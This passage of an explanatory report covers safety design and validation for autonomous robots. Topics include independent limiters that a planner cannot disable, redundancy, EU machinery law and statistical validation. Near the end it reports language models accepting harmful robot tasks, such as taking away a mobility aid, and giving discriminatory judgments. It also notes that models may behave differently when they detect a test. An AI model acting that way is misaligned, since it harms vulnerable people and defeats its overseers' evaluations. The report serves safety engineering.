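- **Level 3:** It examines its surroundings, then plans and carries out the safest quick route to a safe state. A sublevel, 3-1, adds enough reserve power to do this after the main supply fails.
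- **Level 4:** It always moves in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby, for example by keeping a pose from which it would collapse away from people.

Up to level 2, the robot's stopping response doesn't depend on its judgment, so an engineer can trigger it repeatedly and measure what happens. However, the robot might curl up on somebody's foot. At level 3, the robot can avoid the foot if it recognises the foot and chooses well. The stop then depends on the robot's judgment, and a wrong decision can injure the person it is meant to protect. At level 4, the robot has to make such judgments all the time, even when nothing has gone wrong.

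A higher level is therefore safer only if the robot usually judges correctly. Prather and Keller found no standard tests for validating safety functions that depend on balance, so a manufacturer that moves from level 2 to level 3 would have to produce its own validation evidence.

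## Safety functions that do not depend on the robot's decisions

A designer can avoid relying on a robot's judgment in an emergency by splitting the control system into two parts. The planner decides what the robot does and can be as complicated as the task requires. The safety function limits the robot's speed, force or where it can move. The motors carry out the planner's commands only within those limits.

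This is why ISO can set so few requirements for decisions. If a simple function keeps the robot slow near people, a bad decision by the planner will mostly waste time rather than hurt someone. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has a heading for safeguards in its clause on autonomous decisions, which suggests that designers should add protections outside the planner against wrong decisions, as well as improve the planner itself.

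### Sensors, logic and the power to override

Suppose a hospital delivery robot has a learned planner that chooses its routes and speeds, and a separate speed limiter. The limiter needs its own sensors, such as a laser scanner and a counter on the wheels. If it relied on the planner's speed estimate, and the planner wrongly calculated that the robot was standing still, the robot could drive at full speed without the limiter slowing it. The limiter also needs its own logic, preferably on its own processor, so that a crash in the planner doesn't stop the limiter. To let the limiter override the planner, every motor command has to pass through the limiter, or the limiter has to be able to cut the motors' power. The planner must have no way to switch the limiter off.

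A limiter like this is far easier to test than a planner. If it uses only the robot's speed, divided into 40 steps, and the distance to the nearest object, divided into 100 steps, it has 4,000 possible input combinations. A test rig that takes ten seconds for each can test them all in about 11 hours. The planner works from camera images, and even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

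The manufacturer can also replace the planner every week without retesting the limiter, as long as the new planner doesn't change anything the limiter relies on, such as the heaviest load the robot carries.

The disadvantage is that the limiter works the same way whatever the robot's reason for going faster, so it slows a robot taking a defibrillator to a dying patient just as it slows one delivering towels.

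### Redundancy and common-cause failure

The limiter can fail too, so designers often duplicate its critical parts, which is called redundancy. With two scanners, for example, the robot can stop as soon as they disagree. Redundancy works well against random faults because two good scanners rarely fail at the same time.

Redundancy works badly against a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. For example, two identical scanners may both miss a glass door. Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Building Safer Robots*, give the example of a speed sensor that serves both the controller and the safety system. If the sensor reads too low, the controller speeds the robot up, and the safety system doesn't detect the excess speed because it relies on the same reading.

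Even rare common causes can matter more than the limiter's own reliability. Suppose the planner tries to drive too fast near a person once every 100 hours, and the limiter fails once every million hours, the worst rate that performance level d allows. Staff test the limiter every day, so a failure goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. The limiter is then not working for 12 hours in every million. If its failures are independent of the planner's, a dangerous command gets through about once every 8 million hours.

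Now suppose that one in 1,000 of those dangerous commands comes from a fault that also disables the limiter. These commands alone get through once every 100,000 hours, about 80 times as often as before. Making the limiter ten times more reliable would hardly help, because the shared fault would still disable it.

Diversity helps more. A designer can pair a laser scanner with an ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass, or have two teams write the software separately. But diversity is never complete. Both sensors may depend on the same battery, and both teams may have worked from the same faulty specification.

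### The Safety Protection System

Woodman and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory designed the Safety Protection System, an independent safety layer for personal robots. They tried it on a simulated mobile robot that collected parts, checked their quality and put them on a "good" or "bad" conveyor. In one version of the task, the robot also took parts from a person's hand.

They started with a hazard analysis, breaking the task into its simplest steps and examining how each could go wrong. They also used a checklist of what a robot might meet in a factory, a restaurant or a home, such as glass walkways, curtains and children who climb on it. They wrote a safety requirement for each hazard whose risk was too high.

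They then turned the requirements that concerned the control system into 22 "safety policies", software rules that restrict the robot's movements. Three abort the task, for example when the robot detects a fire. Fourteen stop some or all movements, for example when the floor is too wet or the gripper squeezes too hard. The other five slow the robot down, for example when it detects a person. Seven of the 22 rules, including the one on wet floors, came from the checklist, not the step-by-step analysis.

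A rule can restrict one direction of movement and leave the others free, so a robot that has reached a table can't drive forward but can still back away. If two rules apply, the system uses the stricter one, and if they contradict each other, the robot stops.

Woodman and colleagues could take some rules directly from standards, such as ISO's limit of 250 mm per second for an industrial robot in reduced-speed mode. But they found no other requirement they could turn into a rule in the American industrial robot standard of the time, because most requirements described qualities the finished robot should have without giving numbers.

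#### Acting on uncertain readings

Each sensor reading comes with a confidence level, and the required confidence depends on the risk. Restricting the robot requires less confidence than permitting it to continue. When the robot is carrying something, a confidence of 0.25 that a person is present is enough to slow it down, but a rule permitting normal speed would need a confidence of 0.75.

The system calculates confidence as 2r − σ/n, where r is the confidence that the rule requires, n is the number of readings, and σ is their standard deviation. The formula detects noisy readings but not consistent mistakes, such as a camera always classifying a person in a wheelchair as furniture. If a sensor returns the same wrong distance every time, σ is zero and the confidence is as high as it can be.

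#### What the tests showed

In the main test, 72 seconds into the task, Woodman and colleagues injected a fault that ordered the robot to drive forward while it stood in front of a table. The safety layer blocked the order and prevented a collision. The researchers acknowledge that they expected this result, since they already had a rule for tables. The test is good evidence that the override works, but no evidence that 22 rules are enough.

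The safety layer took 218 milliseconds on average to react to a person stepping in front of the robot. The robot was moving at 0.15 m/s, so it travelled about 3 cm in that time. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 33 cm.

A second test shows how easily a mistake can get into even a short rule. As described, the robot should stop if an obstacle is closer than 200 mm or if confidence in the reading falls below 0.7. The rule printed in the paper stops the robot only if the obstacle is close and confidence is at least 0.7, so it would let the robot drive on with a dead sensor. This is probably an error in the write-up, because the robot's rule did respond when the sensor failed. The rule is only a few lines long, so a reader can find the mistake in a minute, which would hardly be possible with a learned planner.

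The safety layer has its own logic and can override the controllers, but it isn't fully independent of them. It shares their sensors and apparently runs on the same computer. Some of its rules also depend on information from the controllers, such as whether the robot is carrying something. If a controller wrongly reports that the gripper is empty, the rule that slows a loaded robot near people doesn't take effect. Woodman and colleagues warn designers to look for such common causes of failure during the hazard analysis and to add redundancy or diversity.

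### Limits the safety function can sense

An independent safety function can enforce a limit only if it can sense when the robot is about to cross that limit. For "Do not enter this zone", the function only has to compare the robot's position with a boundary, and for "Do not squeeze harder than 50 N", it needs only a force sensor.

The rule "Do not give the wrong medicine" may not meet the condition. Whether a tablet is wrong depends on the patient, the prescription and what the patient has already taken. A function that could determine this would need much of the planner's knowledge and would share many of its weaknesses.

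None of the 22 rules for the part-sorting robot covers its main decision, which is whether a part is good. The robot can keep its distance from people, move slowly and comply with every rule while putting a cracked brake part on the "good" conveyor, and the crack may kill a driver a year later.

Designers can sometimes replace a robot's judgment with a measurable condition. For the medicine robot, a scanner could compare the barcode on the packet with the one on the patient's wristband and keep the gripper closed unless they match. A lock on the dispenser could release no more than one dose every six hours. The scanner catches a packet meant for another patient, and the lock limits an overdose, but neither detects that a doctor prescribed the wrong drug or that a visitor has already given the patient a tablet.

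The tea-serving robot is easier, because a thermometer in the gripper could prevent it from lifting any cup above 50 °C.

Limits are also better at preventing actions than at making them happen. If a robot wrongly decides not to bring someone an asthma inhaler, limiting its speed or force won't help. A simple function can cover some failures to act. For example, a timer can call a nurse if nobody has confirmed the morning medicine by nine o'clock. But for an asthma attack, something has to recognise that the person needs the inhaler.

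### Machine learning inside the safety function

Sometimes the sensing itself requires judgment. A laser scanner detects that something is a metre away but not whether it is a person or a cardboard box, so the robot has to stop for both. A camera with a learned recognition system could let the robot drive close to boxes and stop only for people. The robot would get more done, but its safety would depend on the recognition system never misclassifying a crouching person as a box.

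ISO and IEC deal with this in a joint technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. As defined in the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), its scope covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions:

- AI inside a safety function, such as the camera that recognises people.
- Safety functions without AI that protect people from equipment controlled by AI, such as the speed limiter on the delivery robot.
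- AI that helps engineers design and develop safety functions, for example by writing the limiter's code.

The first is the hardest, because engineers can neither test it completely nor read its code. It also falls outside ISO's report on machine learning in machinery. The second is the approach described so far. The third needn't be a problem if the finished limiter is simple enough for engineers to test completely, whoever or whatever wrote it.

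ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes risk factors and available methods but doesn't prescribe one solution. A seller's summary, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), lists guidance on deriving acceptance criteria and a three-stage principle in which engineers create the model, validate it and then run it. For the camera, engineers could train the model on pictures of people, set a maximum rate of missed people, check the model on new pictures, and then keep the warehouse lighting within the range they tested.

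A designer can also restrict the learned part to adding caution. The laser scanner stops the robot for anything within one metre, and the camera slows it earlier if it recognises a person further away. If the camera misses someone, the scanner still stops the robot. The robot can no longer drive close to boxes, but the camera's mistakes do much less damage. Letting the camera overrule the scanner would allow the robot to drive close to boxes, but people's safety would again depend on the camera.

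### What EU law requires of machines that learn

Manufacturers who sell machinery in the EU must comply with the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive and, unlike the standards, is binding. It excludes most household appliances that other EU laws cover, probably including robot vacuum cleaners.

Several of the regulation's provisions apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation's lists of definitions don't include this phrase. A robot that keeps learning in the customer's building clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the phrase covers a robot that stopped learning after its manufacturer trained it.

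#### Foreseeable changes

Under Annex III, Part B, the risk assessment must include hazards that may arise later as the machine's behaviour evolves in intended ways, if the manufacturer can foresee them when the machine goes on the market. For example, if a delivery robot learns faster routes from experience, the manufacturer should expect it to take corners more tightly over time.

This provision doesn't help with changes that nobody could foresee. Limits on what the machine can do, whatever it learns, have to cover those.

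#### Fixed limits and a defined task

Under Section 1.2.1 of the same annex, the manufacturer establishes the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A robot may therefore learn to drive better as long as it does not raise its own speed limit. This rule is close to a legal version of the split between planner and limiter.

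The control system of a self-evolving machine must also not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The movement space is easy to enforce because a simple function can monitor its boundary. The task is harder to enforce, and the protection it gives depends on how narrowly the manufacturer defines it. If the task is "help in the kitchen", handing someone a glass of cleaning fluid is arguably within it. If the task is "carry these 30 objects between the table and the dishwasher", picking up the bottle of cleaning fluid is clearly outside it, and a barcode reader might be able to prevent that.

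The annex also requires that errors in the control logic of any machine must not lead to hazardous situations. Taken literally, this is stricter than clause 5.12 of ISO 13482, which allows wrong decisions as long as the risk stays acceptable. However, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the annex requires the manufacturer only to come as close as possible.

#### Records, correction and communication

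Manufacturers of self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems must enable the machines to record data on safety-related decisions. These records must go back one year, and a separate log of interventions and safety software versions must go back five years. Both are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

The one-year record covers the safety system's decisions, not everything the planner decides. Investigators should find a trace of what happened if a scanner fails to stop the robot. But this provision may not require any record when the robot chooses the wrong glass and no safety function is involved.

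A self-evolving machine must also be correctable "at all times" so that it stays inherently safe. The text doesn't specify who makes the correction or how. Presumably the manufacturer could restore an earlier version of the software, retrain the machine or narrow its limits.

The European Union's ergonomics rules also require such machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators, such as what the machine will do and why. For example, a delivery robot could project an arrow onto the floor before it turns. The arrow would give people more time to get out of the way, but an explanation of why the robot is turning is useful only if it matches how the planner chose the turn.

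#### Third-party assessment

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a notified body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A notified body is an independent organisation authorised to assess products under EU law. It can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit. If the learned safety system is built into a machine, only that system needs this assessment.

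An ordinary device for detecting people, such as a laser scanner, is on a different list. Its manufacturer can still assess it without a notified body by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A learned planner that performs no safety function doesn't need a notified body just because it is learned, however many choices it makes.

This gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function, which is good on the whole. But it could also discourage them from adding a machine-learning camera as an extra precaution, even where it would prevent accidents.

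### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024. Its high-risk category includes AI systems that are safety components of products requiring third-party assessment. A learned safety component in a robot could therefore have fallen under both laws.

The European Union changed this with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

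EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in its briefing *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers won't, in principle, need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. It adds that this will depend on exactly what the Commission writes.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) write on its behalf that the change followed lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and leaves workers without equivalent protection until the new requirements arrive. They point out that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't replace a missing one.

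The delay is a weak objection to moving machinery out of the AI Act, because the same package postponed the Act's high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. Machines would have had to wait until then even if they had stayed under the Act. Ståhl and Romani also go too far when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, because it has requirements on self-evolving machines and third-party assessment. Their objection about the content of the rules is stronger, because the AI Act has detailed obligations on matters such as data governance and bias, and nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry them over.

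The main example is a forklift truck with an AI emergency brake that fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Machinery Regulation would require a record if the braking system counts as self-evolving. However, that record is only for the authorities, so the provision would not give the driver's safety representative a right to see it.

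## How a robot's decisions are validated

Before a manufacturer sells a forklift with an automatic emergency brake, someone must show that the brake works. Robot standards call this validation, which means showing by test, analysis or inspection that the finished machine meets its safety requirements. An engineer can validate a brake by driving the truck at a dummy and measuring where it stops, but it is harder to find an equivalent test for a robot's decision.

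### Inspecting, measuring and testing

ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 name almost the same validation methods. Jacobs's *Validierung der funktionalen Sicherheit bei der mobilen Manipulation mit Servicerobotern*, a German guide for manufacturers written while ISO 13482 was still a draft, lists visual inspection, practical tests, measurement, observation of the robot at work, and review of data and documents. For a robot that serves tea, an engineer might look for sharp edges, press the emergency button, measure how hard the gripper squeezes, watch the robot for a day, and read its circuit diagrams and software.

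Japan's labour ministry, MHLW, combines several of these methods in a test for a cart that follows a worker. The inspector first checks on paper that the manufacturer has chosen the required performance level properly. The inspector then checks circuit diagrams and calculations to confirm that the safety-related part of the control system is independent of the rest and reaches that level. The last step is a physical test. The tester dresses a mannequin in work trousers of an ordinary colour, pulls it along at 2 m/s with the cart following, and then stops the mannequin. The cart passes if it stops at least 30 cm from the mannequin.

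One successful stop in the practical test shows that the cart can stop, but gives almost no evidence of whether it will fail once in a thousand hours or once in a million. The paperwork covers this with the manufacturer's calculations, which are based on the failure rates of the parts.

Jacobs proposes further tests for mobile robots with arms. To find the braking distance, the engineer drives the robot at full speed along a straight track with exchangeable floor panels, triggers a stop, and records the positions with an external device such as a laser tracker. The robot's own wheel counter isn't reliable enough because the wheels can slip. In another version, a dummy stands in the robot's path or lies in it like a fallen person. Jacobs wants at least three runs in each configuration, normally with the heaviest load and at top speed.

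Three runs are very few, since a robot that failed 63% of the time would still pass all three about one time in 20. This hardly matters for braking distance, because the result varies little from run to run and the engineer can choose the worst conditions in advance. A robot's decisions are less predictable. Japan's AI safety institute (AIセーフティ・インスティテュート) warns in its guide to robots that use AI, *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026), that tiny changes in the input can lead to responses or actions the user didn't intend. An engineer who doesn't know which changes do this can't choose the worst conditions in advance.

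Jacobs found no validation methods for the camera systems that robots increasingly used to detect people, or for robots that navigate changing surroundings on their own. He also complained that many standards state their requirements precisely but allow a lot of latitude in how to check them.

### ISO's tests for personal care robots

In 2020, ISO published a technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1, with test methods for personal care robots. The tests include voltage, noise, surface temperature, collisions, wear, balance and stopping distances. Fifteen of them concern a mobile robot's stability while it travels, for example when it drives down a slope at top speed, turns on the spot on an incline or crosses a gap. The annexes describe artificial tissue and surrogate skin for judging injuries, and a dummy that takes the rider's place on a self-balancing person carrier.

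One clause, "Test of reliability of autonomous decisions and actions", does address decisions, and its only test is object identification. The clause fills about a page, while the 15 stability tests fill about eleven. ISO's free preview shows only the headings, not how many objects the robot has to identify or how unusual they are. The clause has no heading for pass or fail criteria, but neither do the neighbouring clauses on obstacles and navigation.

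Object identification is worth testing. AIセーフティ・インスティテュート lists an accident at a distribution centre for farm produce in which a robot mistook a man for a box and crushed him to death. But a robot can identify an object correctly and still make a bad decision, such as bringing cleaning fluid to someone who asked for a drink. Of IEC's four functions, the test covers monitoring but perhaps not how the robot generates and selects its options.

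The manufacturer chooses which tests to run, and with what settings, based on its own risk assessment, according to ISO's summary of the report. This is sensible because the machines differ so much. An exoskeleton, for example, does not need a test for driving over gaps. But if the manufacturer does not list a wrong decision as a hazard, the tests will probably not cover it.

When ISO published the test methods, it advised readers to apply them with care because few people had tried them and too few laboratories could run them for a formal comparison. In such a comparison, several laboratories carry out the same test and check whether their results agree.

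China adopted the report as a guidance document in 2024. Its English text, SAMR and SAC's *Robotics—Application of GB/T 36530* (2024), tells testers to use the worst-case operating conditions where applicable, to keep people away from the robot where possible, and to simulate them with dummies. Dummies work well in collision tests because they can have the weight and padding of a human body. They are poor substitutes when the robot has to judge what somebody wants, because they don't reproduce behavior such as mumbling, dozing off or changing one's mind.

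### A robot that asks before it acts

A published hazard analysis for a robot that helps people put on a jacket or shoes includes many such misunderstandings. The analysts went through the task step by step and considered what would happen if the robot left out an action, did something nobody had requested, acted too early or too late, or got a detail wrong. They listed the user's likely mistakes separately. Four of the entries, slightly shortened, are:

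| What goes wrong | Possible result | Remedy | Hazard level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confused user makes the wrong gesture | The robot misinterprets what the user wants | Compare the gesture with other signals, such as speech, and ask the user to confirm if it is still unclear | Low |
| The user says the wrong thing | The robot may start the wrong task | Use several signals and ask if in doubt | Medium |
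| The robot detects the user's pose wrongly | It plans the arm's path from false information | Use several sensors, and ask the user if detection takes too long | High |
| The user wanders into the arm's path | The arm hits the user | Track the user, sound an alarm at a set boundary, and have an emergency stop | High |

When the robot asks for confirmation, it hands part of the decision back to a person. This only works if the robot detects that a gesture is unclear and the user answers correctly. Suppose the robot misreads 20 gestures in 1,000. It rates 18 of these as unclear and asks about them, and the user corrects 17. The robot then carries out three wrong actions instead of 20. Better answers from the user could prevent only one of the three, because the robot never asked about the other two.

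The designer could make the robot ask for confirmation more often, but a person who has to confirm every sleeve will soon say yes without thinking. The hazard analysis rates wrong feedback from a user as a medium hazard because the user may collide with the moving arm.

A tester can check fairly easily whether a robot asks for clarification, for example by making 200 deliberately unclear gestures and counting how often it asks. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AIセーフティ・インスティテュート) recommends checks of this kind. In one of its examples, a user tells the robot to put something "in the usual place", and the robot may guess too boldly at what the user means. The robot should ask again if an instruction makes no sense, and if its recognition is uncertain, it should hold back, suggest something else or call for help. If nobody can inspect the robot's reasoning directly, the institute suggests judging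 it from the robot's inputs, actions and logs in situations chosen beforehand.

The institute sets no pass rates and expects each manufacturer to decide them for its own robot. It classes the soundness of a robot's judgment only as a psychological risk, which is odd because its examples include a robot entering places where it shouldn't go. Its separate criterion for physical safety covers the movements that follow from a judgment, so the gap may be mostly a matter of labelling.

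The emergency stop in the last row of the table differs from the other rows because it doesn't depend on what the user meant by stepping forward. An engineer can push a dummy into the arm's path and measure whether the arm stops in time.

### The hours needed to prove reliability

A manufacturer might be able to validate the robot's judgment too by running the robot for long enough, and some statistics show how long that would take.

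If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Suppose a test of n hours ends without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which such a lucky result would have had a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a manufacturer whose robot runs for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, the robot has to run for three million hours without a dangerous failure.

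A single robot would need 342 years for this. A thousand robots running day and night would need about four months, but a small company with 50 care robots each working eight hours a day would need more than 20 years. One dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Manufacturers of safety functions avoid this wait by calculating a function's failure rate from the known failure rates of its relays, sensors and processors, but they have no such data for a robot's errors of judgment.

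Suppose the dressing robot interprets ten gestures an hour and gets 1% of them wrong. That is 0.1 mistakes an hour, or 100,000 times the limit of one per million hours. The comparison is a little unfair because performance levels count only dangerous failures, and most misread gestures would only make the robot choose the wrong shoe. But even if only one mistake in 1,000 is dangerous, the rate is still 100 times too high.

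If every mistake were dangerous, the robot could misread no more than one gesture in ten million. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million correct interpretations in a row to show this. Checking them at five seconds each would take one person about 21 years of full-time work. Recordings and simulations make the test much faster, but someone still has to establish the right answers and show that the recordings resemble the gestures of future users.

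This is the main reason designers validate a limit on a decision's effects instead. If a slipping clutch keeps the dressing robot from pulling hard enough to hurt a shoulder, an engineer can test that limit in a day by attaching a force gauge and trying the arm in its worst positions. The robot may still misread a gesture every ten hours, but it will usually just put the jacket on the wrong arm.

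For decisions that no simple limit covers, such as the choice between two medicines, the manufacturer needs other evidence that the robot chooses well.

### Searching, comparing and arguing

Car makers face the same problem, because an automated car can cause an accident even when every part works. ISO 21448, the standard for such hazards, distinguishes hazardous situations that engineers already know about from those they don't. Engineers can test the known ones directly, for example by driving towards a low sun that dazzles the camera. They have to search for the unknown ones, and then evaluate the remaining risk before recommending whether to release the system. The standard also has a clause on what to observe once the vehicles are in operation.

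For the dressing robot, a search might reveal that a user's tremor looks like a wave of the hand. The manufacturer would then add tremors to the known situations and test them separately. This is far more efficient than waiting for a user with a tremor to turn up by chance in three million hours. But no search shows how many situations are still undiscovered. A run of new tests that reveals nothing is encouraging, but the rule of three limits how much it proves.

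ISO's technical specification on automated driving, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, includes an example of validation by calculating collision rates. A large fleet of cars can drive enough kilometres for this to be useful. The method would be harder to apply to care robots, because fewer are in use and a wrong choice of medicine or garment doesn't cause visible damage that someone would report to an insurer.

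Another possibility is to compare the robot's results with a person's. AIセーフティ・インスティテュート reasons that this is the remaining option when AI takes over a human role, such as driving, because the usual methods of functional safety are hard to apply. Such a comparison can make the target much easier to reach. For example, if experienced carers misunderstood a patient once in 1,000 requests, a robot that handled 3,000 requests without a mistake would, with 95% confidence, be no worse. At ten requests an hour, the test would take 300 hours.

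Comparing averages leaves out two important differences between carers and robots, though. A carer who misunderstands a patient usually notices within seconds and apologises, while a robot may carry on. Carers also make different mistakes from one another, whereas 1,000 robots running the same software may all misunderstand a patient with an unusual accent.

UL, an American safety organisation, takes a broader approach in UL 4600, its standard for autonomous products. It asks the manufacturer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard doesn't prescribe a single test or pass mark. For the dressing robot, the main claim might be that a misread gesture will not injure anyone. The manufacturer would support that claim with the clutch measurements, the tests of unclear gestures and an analysis of what happens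 if the clutch sticks.

A safety case lets a manufacturer combine evidence that no single test could supply, and requires it to write down its assumptions. But a well-written argument can make a poor assumption easy to miss, such as that every user can speak clearly enough to answer the robot's question. Catching such assumptions depends largely on whether the reviewer is knowledgeable and independent enough to object. UL 3300, which covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, is a more conventional product standard and closer in purpose to ISO 13482.

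ISO has published a separate volume on validating autonomous farm machines, *Agricultural machinery and tractors — Safety of partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machinery* (2024). It sets out principles meant to help others write more specific requirements. Personal care robots have nothing comparable for their decisions beyond the page on object identification.

### Robots run by language models

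Validation is even harder when a robot interprets its instructions with a language model, an AI system that processes and produces text. People can ask such a robot for anything, so testers can't work through a fixed list of tasks. Instead, they usually give the model a wide range of instructions and situations and examine what it agrees to do.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2025) tested several well-known models in two ways. First, they varied the description of a person and asked the models to make choices a robot might face, such as whom to trust or how close to approach. Some answers were openly discriminatory. For example, models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". Second, they gave the models free-form instructions, some harmful, and some models accepted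 tasks such as taking away a person's mobility aid.

Limits on speed and force would not prevent that last action. However, the experiment tested what models accept in text, not whether a real robot could find, grip and move a wheelchair. The models are also several generations old, so the results are better evidence of what testers should look for than of how today's models behave.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark (2025) covers a wider range of dangers. It uses hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes to generate situations in which a robot might do something undesirable, then compares models' judgments with people's. Some tests also gave the models written rules of behaviour. With the best rules, which a model had generated and refined, the judgments agreed with people's in 84.3% of cases.

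The benchmark concentrates on risky situations, while most of a household robot's day consists of harmless ones, so the remaining 15.7% is not the error rate to expect in a home. The figure still matters because risky situations are where a wrong judgment does harm. A robot that met one such situation a week and misjudged 15.7% of them would make about eight potentially harmful misjudgments a year.

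Even if a model refused all of 1,000 dangerous instructions, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its error rate at 0.3%. That bound applies only to instructions like those in the test, and a malicious user would look for different ones. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the test, which is doubtful for systems that can detect signs of a test.

AIセーフティ・インスティテュート recommends starting with simulation, which is cheaper and can't hurt anyone, and then testing real robots with real users. It also suggests red teaming, in which people try to make the robot misbehave. Its guide draws on trials with robots that serve customers in cafés and robots that deliver parcels under remote supervision. The guide doesn't yet cover models that turn images and language directly into movement, but the institute intends to add them in later editions. These models are harder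 to examine because there may be no written plan for a tester to read before the robot moves.

### Changes after approval

All this evidence concerns the robot as it was when tested. ISO's guidelines require a new risk assessment if a software change goes beyond the manufacturer's specified limits.

The care robot Lio, which works in several health care facilities, shows how much a robot can change. Mišeikis, Caroni and colleagues (2020) write in *Lio* that the robot complies with ISO 13482 and can receive software fixes and new functions remotely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its manufacturer adapted it to disinfect door handles and light switches with ultraviolet light and to measure people's body temperature from a distance.

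The lamp added a new hazard because its light can injure eyes and skin. The manufacturer built a covered holder that exposes only the object being disinfected, and had the robot warn anyone it detected nearby. Measuring temperature is less dangerous, but using it to look for people who may be infected comes close to the kind of medical task that would require a new assessment.

A retrained model is harder to notice than a new lamp. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model that interprets speech. The robot's tasks, speed and intended use stay the same, so the update arguably stays within the specified limits and ISO's guidelines don't call for a new assessment. Yet the robot may now misunderstand people it used to understand. The limits don't cover such mistakes because they only describe what the robot is for.

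Frequent updates also leave little time to collect evidence. If 50 robots work eight hours a day and receive a new model every 30 days, each version runs for 12,000 hours. Even if nothing goes wrong, the rule of three shows only that dangerous failures are rarer than one in 4,000 hours. The next update restarts the count unless the manufacturer can show that the new version behaves like the old one in every way that matters for safety. This may be possible for a corrected map but is much harder for a retrained model, because a change meant to improve one kind of answer can affect others.

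A separate limiter can stay unchanged through such updates, but the manufacturer still has to check the robot's decisions. One way is to replay a stored set of difficult situations before each release and compare the new version's choices with the old one's. This can show that an old mistake has returned, but it will reveal a new one only if the set already contains a situation that triggers it. *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* covers field monitoring and managing changes during operation. Japan's AI Safety Institute wants manufacturers to record each change, when it took effect, what it could affect and who was responsible for checking it. These records help investigators find out which version made a bad decision.

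## Existing schemes that grade AI agents by autonomy

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing its own sequence of actions, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment service. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several ways to grade how much these agents do without human involvement.

These schemes don't all measure the same thing. Suppose a purchasing agent can order anything from any website, but its company allows it to spend only $100 without a clerk's approval. The clerk approves every larger order without reading it. A scheme could grade what the agent can do, what the company allows or what the clerk lets it do, and the grades could be quite different.

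### The driving levels

The model for many of these schemes is a scale for cars, J3016, which the engineering association SAE first issued in 2014. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is the result of joint work with ISO. It has six levels:

- **Level 0:** The driver does all the driving.
- **Level 1:** The system either steers or controls the speed.
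- **Level 2:** The system does both, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to correct it.
- **Level 3:** The system does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** The system does all the driving under certain conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop without a driver's help.
- **Level 5:** The system can drive wherever and whenever a human could.

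The conditions at levels 3 and 4 are called the operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where a feature is designed to function. A motorway in dry weather is one example. The levels describe individual features, not whole vehicles, because a driver may switch a feature off or drive somewhere it doesn't work. The same car can be at level 3 on the motorway and level 0 in a car park.

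A higher level of driving automation does not mean a safer car. A level 4 shuttle driving around a private campus at 15 km/h is much less likely to kill someone than a level 2 car at 130 km/h with an inattentive driver. SAE International notes that cars with driving automation at any level may also have features that prevent crashes, such as automatic emergency braking. Adding these features to a level 0 car does not raise its level.

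J3016 grades how designers have divided the driving between person and system. The level itself imposes no obligation, although lawmakers can attach one.

### Profiles instead of a single grade

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to AI agents in general. A system at the bottom of the scale can act only as its principal (the person or organisation it works for) dictates. The paper defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, so the scale mainly grades what a system can do.

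"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" treats autonomy as insufficient on its own. It also grades systems on efficacy (roughly, how much effect a system has on its surroundings), the complexity of their goals, and generality (how many kinds of task they can handle). The four grades together form an "agentic profile". The paper gives profiles for the Go program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's driverless cars.

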